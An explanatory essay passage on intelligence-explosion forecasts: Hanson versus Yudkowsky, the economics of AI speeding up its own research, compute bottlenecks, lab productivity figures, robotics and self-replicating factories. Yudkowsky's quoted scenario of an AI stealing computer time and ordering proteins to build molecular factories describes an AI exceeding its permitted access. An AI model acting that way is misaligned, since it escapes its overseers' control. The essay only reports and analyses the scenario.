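### Hanson's copies and Yudkowsky's single system

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both accept that a mind could run as software, but they disagree about whether the resulting growth would spread through the whole economy or begin inside one system. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes both positions, starting with Hanson's 1998 work on an economy of emulated brains, or "ems".

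A company can't simply buy more engineers, because each one takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. In Hanson's economy, it could buy another computer and run another copy of an engineer it already has. More workers would produce more output, which would pay for more computers and therefore more workers, restoring the link between wealth and population. Hanson predicted that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, even though no copy would need to be more intelligent than the original person. Sandberg likewise found that growth would probably become extremely rapid if people could copy mental skills.

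Yudkowsky is more interested in minds that become better. He asks how much further improvement each improvement produces, and illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, started by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, a figure known as k, so the number of neutrons doubled after about 1,155 rounds. Doubling took two minutes because the reaction could grow only with the help of the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had given the same k on their own, doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. The example shows that the delay before each return can matter as much as its size, though Yudkowsky does not claim that minds resemble uranium.

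Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For example, if improvement rises only with the logarithm of effort, 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of improvement, and adding those 3 to the effort raises the yield to only 3.0013. Human workers then remain cheaper than machines, much as Bowden said in 1962. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are large and quick because a system can rewrite its own software or buy or steal time on other computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

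In Yudkowsky's example of an intelligence explosion, the system becomes intelligent enough to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by e-mail, and uses them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved the first step in 2020, but not the others. Predicting protein structures evidently takes much less general ability than the example suggests, so success at it is weak evidence that an explosion is under way, though one could still begin in some other way.

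The case for combustion starts from economic history. Intelligent people have long reinvested what they learn, and economic growth has been roughly exponential. No person or company contributes more than a small fraction of progress in computing, and on this view neither would the first human-level AI. Yudkowsky answers that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could, so their record may be a poor guide. He adds that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that returns on better brains do not fall sharply. He acknowledges that this is a great simplification, and how hard a problem is for natural selection may be weak evidence of how hard it is for a programmer.

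The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky depends largely on how much of an AI's improvement comes from its own work. If one system accounts for 1 per cent of all progress on AI, doubling its output speeds up progress by 1 per cent, and its rivals benefit from most of the same discoveries. If it accounts for 90 per cent, doubling its output nearly doubles the pace, and its rivals quickly fall behind. Both could be right at different times, since a system might start near 1 per cent and end near 90 per cent.

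## Whether software can speed up its own improvement

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on whether machines that are better at design build proportionally better successors. AI companies now use their own systems for much of their AI research, so people can start to measure this, at least for software.

Software speeding up its own improvement is usually called recursive self-improvement. According to *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for research that no longer involves humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress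 without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. Good's intelligence explosion requires at least this kind of acceleration.

### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI can contribute to its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which then run more capable AI. In the chip production loop, robots build and operate chip factories, and the extra chips train AI that designs better robots.

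If the software loop is strong enough on its own, the result is a software explosion. Davidson and his co-authors call the result an AI-technology explosion if AI must also improve the chips, and a full-stack explosion if AI must manufacture them too.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Explosion once this loop joins | Odds that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective computing power |
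|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | Software | About 50% | 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to print a stock of new chips | AI-technology | About 75% | A further 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | Full-stack | About 90% | A further 10^5-fold |

Effective computing power counts better software as if it were extra hardware. The odds are the authors' own judgements. They apply only once AI does all the work in the relevant loops, and they leave out regulation and conflict. With each successive row, an explosion becomes more likely but slower. All the evidence below concerns the software loop, because it is the only one that AI has come close to taking over.

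### One number decides between explosion and fizzle

Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so doubling it halves the number of chips required. The number r is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Ideas usually get harder to find, and r measures how quickly.

Suppose that r is 1.2 and that researchers have so far put in 100 years of work. To double efficiency, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, which takes another 78 years of work. The next doubling takes 139. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the first doubling also lets twice as many AI researchers run. They have 1.78 times as much work to do and twice the workforce, so the second doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the first. In general, each doubling takes

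2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. For r = 0.8 the factor is 1.19, and progress slows down even though AI does everything.

The same assumptions lead to Sandberg's growth equation. Let A be software efficiency and R cumulative effort. Leaving out constants, A = R^r, and effort accumulates at the rate R′ = A because the workforce grows with efficiency. Then

A′ = rR^(r − 1) × A = rA^(2 − 1/r),

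so φ = 2 − 1/r. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and slower than exponential otherwise.

Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The table shows what that range implies if the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

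| r | φ | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.83 | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 0.61 | 2 days | 15 months |

An estimate that ranges from 15 months to 9,000 years is of little use for forecasting, but it does show that present evidence is compatible with an explosion either happening or failing to happen.

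### How researchers estimate r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with estimated growth in software efficiency. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields include 1.

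Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision work that contributed much to residual connections, which language models rely on. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another method, using figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's spending on computing doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, total effort doubled about 1.7 times a year. Software efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, so r is just below 1.

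Chan and his co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, used the paper-based estimates to calculate how much progress would speed up if AI took over all the research. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Their average r is about 1.39, so by the formula above each doubling should take 82 per cent as long as the last. They get 76 per cent because their equation has the pace of research rise 2.6-fold when the workforce doubles. This is odd, since they also warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months. The larger risk is their assumption that r stays constant and that nothing else holds research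 back.

### Experiments need chips

AI could supply plenty of researchers. Chan and his colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. AI systems use around 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. But all of them would need to test their ideas on the same limited supply of chips, which software cannot increase.

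Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter by treating research effort as a weighted product of labour and computing. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, extra labour counts for only a third as much as before. An r of 1.2 falls to 0.4, and an r of 1.9 falls to 0.63. All their estimates then fall below 1, so the explosion would die out.

Another standard formula sets a ceiling on the speed-up. With computing power K and labour L each normalised to 1 today, let the pace of progress be

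(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A negative ρ (rho) means that neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ = −0.2 and labour grows without limit while K stays at 1, the labour term vanishes and the pace approaches (½)^(−5), or 32 times today's. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar ceiling of about 30 for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. A thirtyfold speed-up would still fit a year's progress into twelve days. With ρ = −1, the ceiling is only twofold.

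Nobody knows how far AI companies can replace computing with labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing are strong substitutes. In the other, useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and extra researchers without extra chips achieve almost nothing.

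Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives a reason to take the pessimistic model seriously. His team found, roughly, that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and check. Chan and his colleagues answer that researchers may learn to extrapolate better from small experiments, and that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. The first reply is more promising, because better software also makes the largest training runs more effective. If an experiment must be a fixed fraction of such a run, it still needs as much computing power as before.

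Human labour could also be a bottleneck if some tasks resist automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes growth in the number of AI researchers from the rate at which human-only tasks disappear. In the long run, the slower of the two determines how fast research capacity grows. Suppose that r is 1.25, but that efficiency must double twice to remove enough human-only work to double research capacity. The loop then fizzles, although it would have exploded with full automation.

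### The laboratories' own figures

Most measurements of AI doing AI research come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reports that its AI system, Claude, wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The company also tracks how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and his colleagues, this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

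These numbers show who does the work, but the prediction is about how fast the work goes. Anthropic's figures are smaller when they measure that speed more directly. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. In its Risk Report for August 2026, the company calls its research significantly faster but does not yet believe that it is moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

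The figures are compatible, because if writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit because humans must still review the code, and reviewing is now the slow part.

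People also disagree about how much a gain in labour productivity speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only with about a fortyfold gain from AI, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required gain at about fivefold and doubts that staff had become four times as productive. If both the fourfold gain and Redwood's fivefold estimate were right, Anthropic's progress should already have nearly doubled.

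An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to such agents grew a hundredfold over six months. A company would be unlikely to spend so much on tools it found useless, but spending measures input rather than output. If a hundredfold rise in input produced only a modest rise in output, that would be evidence against an intelligence explosion.

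Evidence on the quality of models' research is mixed. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step of a project, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for models released in 2025. But GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

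### Time horizons and a crowded ceiling

METR, an organization outside the laboratories, records how long skilled people take on software and research tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length, called the time horizon, at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three since 2024, according to the figures Chan and his colleagues use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration in the time horizon, of 40 per cent in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five. Growth in Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024.

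Neither change is good evidence of self-improvement, because AI did little AI research in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which allows only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, did not accelerate. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

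The time horizon may also not show the next change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what the existing tasks can measure. Models that reach this limit may get similar results even if they differ greatly in ability.

Some observers saw Mythos Preview as the first sign of an intelligence explosion. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers more ordinary explanations. The model was probably larger than its predecessors, so extra computing power may have produced the jump. If so, later models would fall back towards the old trend. Anthropic had also calculated the score from its internal benchmarks. The technology writer Ramez Naam used Claude to help convert it to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive gain. His critique is reasonable, but his conversion is shaky because at least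 one older model on his graph does not match its published score.

### Not yet strong enough to sustain itself

In Epoch's data, each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Capabilities Index. Cunningham and his colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same. They set r at 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because both roughly tripled each year. On these assumptions, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

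They compare this with Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity has quadrupled since then, each point raised it by about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent per point, it would have grown more than ninefold.

So the loop falls short even with a fourfold figure, which the paper describes as very likely too high. This is the best calculation so far but, as the paper acknowledges, it is rough. The threshold drops to about 8 per cent if r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and Anthropic would already be past it, but it rises to nearly 40 per cent if r is 0.4. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year in which each new model seemed to help more than the last, so the latest models may well add more than 9 per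 cent.

### What would settle it

The clearest evidence for the prediction would be each doubling of software efficiency taking less time than the last, after allowing for growth in computing power, while AI did an increasing share of the research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a similar test. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and the gains must continue over a sequence of systems.

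The series would have to be fairly long. With r = 1.2, a six-month doubling would be followed by one of 5.3 months. Nobody could detect that difference today, because published estimates of software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. After six doublings, though, the doubling time would have halved.

An early acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. Total computing falls by only about half, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects similar friction to make progress closer to linear than exponential, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents.

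If AI did nearly all the research and software efficiency still took as long as before to double, or longer, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. It would also be strong evidence against it if software progress slowed whenever the supply of chips grew more slowly. Ho and Whitfill suggest a direct experiment that would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers. If those with small budgets found few useful improvements, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would probably do no better.

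AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence now. Cunningham and his colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances their AI systems produce. Even if the evidence clearly showed that software cannot speed up its own improvement, better chips and more factories could still accelerate progress, though only as fast as people or robots could build them.

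## The robotic framing: bodies, factories and self-replicating machines

In the robotic framing, intelligence is competence in the physical world. A machine is intelligent to the extent that it can do tasks such as finding a cup of coffee on a cluttered table and carrying it upstairs without spilling it. The singularity arrives when machines can sense, act and build more machines well enough to multiply without human workers. A program that rewrites its own code would not be enough, because people would still have to mine the copper and pour the concrete for its data centres.

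The robotic framing holds that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world, a thesis called embodiment. It also holds that machines will transform the economy only when they can make everything they need to make more machines.

One can accept either claim without the other. The economists Trammell and Korinek, for example, find that fully automated production, in which machines replicate themselves, would dramatically raise economic growth, and this finding doesn't depend on embodiment. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not cause it.

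### Moravec's robot descendants

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the framing its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He thought of intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would learn from us and eventually take our place. In 1999 he described four generations of general-purpose robots and gave the computing power of each in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

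| Generation | MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | Lizard | Does simple chores exactly as programmed |
| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns from success and failure on the job |
| Third | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a mental simulation |
| Fourth | 100 million | Human | Abstracts and generalises |

Sales of each generation of robots would pay for the next. A cheap cleaning robot would find a mass market, competitors would invest in better arms and sensors, and the improved robots would attract more customers. This positive feedback would at first depend on human engineers and buyers. Robots would not take over research or run companies without human employees or investors until the fourth generation, which Moravec expected by about 2040. People would then live much as comfortable retirees do now.

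Robots would also have an advantage over animals, each of which has to learn for itself. Moravec (1998) pointed out in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* that a manufacturer can train a program once on a large computer and copy the result into any number of robots with cheaper computers. If one robot learned to iron a shirt, every robot of the same design could do it the next day.

### From the retina to the brain

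Moravec based his figure for the fourth generation on the retina, which scientists understand well and whose work resembles that of a robot vision program. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A program needs around 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

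He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

The multiplier is the weakest step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in his first book he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10 million MIPS. In his second he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got ten times as much. His 1998 chapter puts the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, which would give a multiplier of 1,000 and an answer of 1 million MIPS. That is a hundredth of his second estimate, but an error of that size would shift his forecast by less than seven years if computing power per dollar doubled every year, as he thought it had in the 1990s.

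Moravec also assumed that programmers could replace whole groups of neurons with efficient code that does the same job. His total allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one, so the total is not an estimate for whole-brain emulation. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too slow.

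A current server with eight AI chips performs about 3 × 10^16 simple operations a second, 300 times what Moravec thought necessary. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder, uses a 2020 estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the brain, ten times Moravec's number. The plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

In 1999 Moravec said it would count against his view if robots still lacked a skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Skilled use of the hands now looks like such a skill. He could reply that the software is late, or that matching the brain takes computing power near the top of the range, but fast hardware has clearly not been enough. His adviser John McCarthy had argued that existing computers were fast enough and that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy was surely wrong about the computers, which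 then managed about 1 MIPS, but he may have been right about the breakthroughs.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or in intelligence tests, yet could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels effortless because a large, highly refined part of the brain does it unconsciously, whereas we do arithmetic with neurons that evolved for other things, which makes it feel hard. He thought a few hundred neurons wired for calculation could do in milliseconds what takes a person minutes.

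The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox is not a general law. A general law would imply that machines should master mathematics long before housework, and that the robotic singularity should come late. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he writes that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it looks true only because AI researchers ignore most tasks. They aren't interested in tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. They concentrate on tasks that only people or only machines do well, and within that selection the tasks that are hard for people are bound to look easy for machines, and the reverse.

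Narayanan also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. It improved dramatically around 2012, thanks to ideas that mostly predated *Mind Children* and to graphics chips that could run them. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough. His doubts about machine reasoning are more open to challenge, since AI systems have begun to solve open problems in mathematics. But he claims that machines reason well mainly where a computer can check the results, as it can with a proof.

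His criticism doesn't refute Moravec's original observation. Computers did beat people at checkers while robots struggled to cross a room, but we can't use that to predict how long the remaining physical skills will take.

### Brooks expects slow, piecemeal change

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has emphasized the body as much as Moravec has. In the 1980s he built robots that reacted directly to what they sensed, without a detailed internal model of the world. He was largely responsible for the layered method that Nourbakhsh found so prone to side effects.

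Brooks expects nothing like a singularity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to match human manual work at lower cost within decades. Researchers have worked on robot hands for more than sixty years, but factories still mostly use two parallel fingers or a suction cup. No one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. In Brooks's view, each physical skill is a separate engineering problem, so progress comes one job at a time.

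Many companies hope to avoid solving those problems separately by training robots on videos of people at work. Brooks objects that the videos contain no information about touch or force. Machine learning succeeded with speech partly because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs, but engineers know much less about recording touch. His colleague Benjie Holson guesses from published videos that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels. He has also proposed challenges for robots that any eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

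Brooks sees no equivalent of Moore's law for robot bodies either. A smaller transistor still does its job and costs less, but an arm that lifts heavy boxes cannot shrink in the same way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his guess that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall fourfold. That would mean halving only twice, whereas by Kurzweil's figures the price of computation halved twice in about two years.

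Brooks's current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why they should fund wheels when humanoids are about to take over. This gives him a commercial reason to be sceptical of humanoids, though his technical points don't depend on it.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, disagrees with him about hardware. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery that way. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sensors. If a skilled operator can manage with such crude tools, what robots lack must be control. This is a good reply, although a hook does give its wearer some feedback, through the pull of its cable on the shoulder.

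The disagreement could be settled one task at a time by having an operator try each task through the robot's own cameras and grippers. If the operator succeeded, better software should eventually succeed too, but otherwise the robot would need better hands or sensors. Operators can already fold towels this way, but they probably can't complete many of Holson's challenges because they cannot yet feel what the robot's fingers are doing.

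### Whether language models show that minds need no body

Many researchers expected that a machine would need some experience of the world before it could use language well. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that the sure way to build a thinking machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the machine roam the countryside to learn, though he thought this too difficult at the time. Language models learned from text instead. Brooks admits that their success astonished him, and that they achieved it without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need.

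On one view, AI systems refute the claim that intelligence requires a body, because they can explain how to change a tyre and write working software without ever having touched anything. Binder goes further, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.

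Defenders of embodiment can answer that the models still depend on bodies, because they learn from text written by humans with hands and eyes. Those writers left out whatever they never needed to put into words, such as how tightly to grip a wet glass. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill and may depend on older abilities.

Language models seem to refute the strong claim that a machine needs its own body to do anything intelligent. They don't refute the weaker claim that physical skill requires physical experience. Binder's argument doesn't refute it either, because operating a robot remotely is itself a remote job, so an AI that couldn't control a robot hand wouldn't meet his definition. But if systems without bodies can do research, embodiment is no longer a reason to think that robots must come before a singularity, and the case for the robotic framing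 depends mostly on production.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that a machine can, in principle, build a complete copy of itself. His design has four parts:

- a description, a coded list of instructions for building the machine;
- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
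- a controller, which runs the other parts in the right order.

The controller first has the constructor read the description and build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine, and switches that machine on.

Using the description twice avoids an endless regress. If the description had to contain complete instructions for making itself, those instructions would need their own instructions, and so on. Because the copier duplicates the description, the description has to cover only the other three parts. Biologists discovered a few years later that living cells similarly use their DNA in two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring.

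Von Neumann's machine takes ready-made parts from an unlimited store. He admitted that this left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. Today the description would be a set of design files, which any computer can copy, and the controller would be software. A real robot factory would still have to make or obtain its motors, chips and steel.

### A million robots, doubling every year

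In 2025 Forethought used the term "industrial explosion" for a process in which robots build factories that build more robots. This process includes the chip production loop.

Suppose that a million robots can double their number every year. After ten years there are

1,000,000 × 2^10 = 1.024 billion robots.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Robots after ten years | Time to reach a billion |
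|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.05 trillion | 5 years |
| 1 year | 1.02 billion | 10 years |
| 2 years | 32 million | 20 years |
| 4 years | 5.7 million | 40 years |
| 8 years | 2.4 million | 80 years |

All of these rows show exponential growth. Davidson and colleagues reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, as long as natural resources last. If the robots also improved their own design, growth would become hyperbolic.

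Binder bases his estimate of the doubling time, about a year, on United States government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds the buildings and equipment that each industry uses, replaces workers with robots and computers, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if all its output went into making more of itself. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after a different piece of von Neumann's work. In a central case, with factories running as hard as in a national emergency, the rate is 0.788 a year. The doubling time is then 0.693 ÷ 0.788, or about ten and a half months.

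Today's economy grows far more slowly than one with self-replicating machines could, because a new factory is useless without people to work in it. We therefore consume about four-fifths of what we produce and use most of the rest to replace things that wear out. If factories could also make their workers, reinvesting much more would be profitable. In Binder's example, a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. But the number of robots could not double that quickly, because more robots also require more mines, power stations and machine tools.

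Binder assumes full automation and no other new technology. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight months with better production methods. The person who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that his work showed an industrial explosion to be possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. This is fair, because Binder's tables cannot show whether full automation will happen. Binder himself writes that an economist who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that it will not.

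### What lengthens the doubling time

Binder estimates the effect of several obstacles, mostly one at a time.

| Obstacle | Resulting doubling time |
|---|---|
| Poorer metal ores | About a week longer |
| Delays in construction | Well under two years |
| Half of output goes to consumption | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, with factories working today's hours | Just over two years |

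Several of these would probably apply together, so two years may be optimistic. Energy is a larger problem than metal. Building enough factories and equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Construction delays also slow growth, because resources committed to an unfinished factory produce nothing. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, long enough for a whole doubling.

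The early years would also be slower, because today's economy has few robots and is short of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Overall production would take several years to double.

Any part that robots cannot make could slow growth much more. Suppose the million robots can make everything except their chips, and the existing chip factories can supply enough chips for five million new robots a year. The population doubles every year for three years, to eight million, and then grows by only five million a year. After ten years there are 43 million robots instead of a billion.

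Readers of Binder's work disagreed with him about whether chips would be such a bottleneck. He replied that chips account for only a small share of the equipment in a self-reproducing economy. That share depends on how much computing a robot worker needs, which Moravec tried to estimate. With the 2020 figure for the brain's computing, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. If the brain does a hundred times as much computing, which is within the range Binder cites, the same server replaces only one or two. Each robot's chips would then cost far more than its $30,000 body. Binder doubts that these costs would last, because the price of running AI is falling quickly.

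He is also not very worried about tasks that resist automation. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if the remaining task is easy to learn, but few of those workers could do a task such as repairing a machine that etches chips.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

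Robots are not yet multiplying nearly this fast. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. Humanoids are far rarer, and market analysts' estimates of worldwide shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,000. These include machines that companies and universities buy for research, so fewer are doing useful work. Starting from 16,000, it takes six doublings to reach the million robots in the example.

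The most reliable robots each do one task. Factory arms have precisely repeated programmed movements for more than half a century, and suction grippers handle parcels. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), says one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Newer systems, trained on recordings of people operating robots, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

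General-purpose robots do much worse. In December 2025, Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* reported that many humanoids still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, or one that could repeatedly help an elderly person out of bed or with washing. He doesn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030. Even robots that seem to work alone often have human help. Driverless Waymo taxis have remote staff who can give a car instructions when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers who come to shut a door that a passenger left open.

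Factories are easier for robots to work in than homes, since engineers can design them around simple grippers and keep the floor clear. Robots might therefore be able to build robots before they can safely help someone into a bath. Repairs would be harder, because machines break down in ways no one planned for, and a mechanic often has to find the fault by touch in a space too narrow to see into.

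## The hybrid framing: humans joined with machines

In the hybrid framing, or intelligence amplification (IA) scenario, greater-than-human intelligence comes from combining people and machines. Intelligence belongs to the combined system, such as a chemist and her software, so humans remain part of whatever becomes superintelligent. People and machines continue to depend on each other, as robots still depend on people for repairs, awkward jobs and shutting the doors of driverless taxis.

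Some writers instead use "hybrid" to mean a convergence of several sciences that jointly produce the singularity. Neither kind of hybrid requires the other. A chemist can join with a computer through an ordinary keyboard, and several sciences could jointly produce a robot with no human part.

### From symbiosis to amplification

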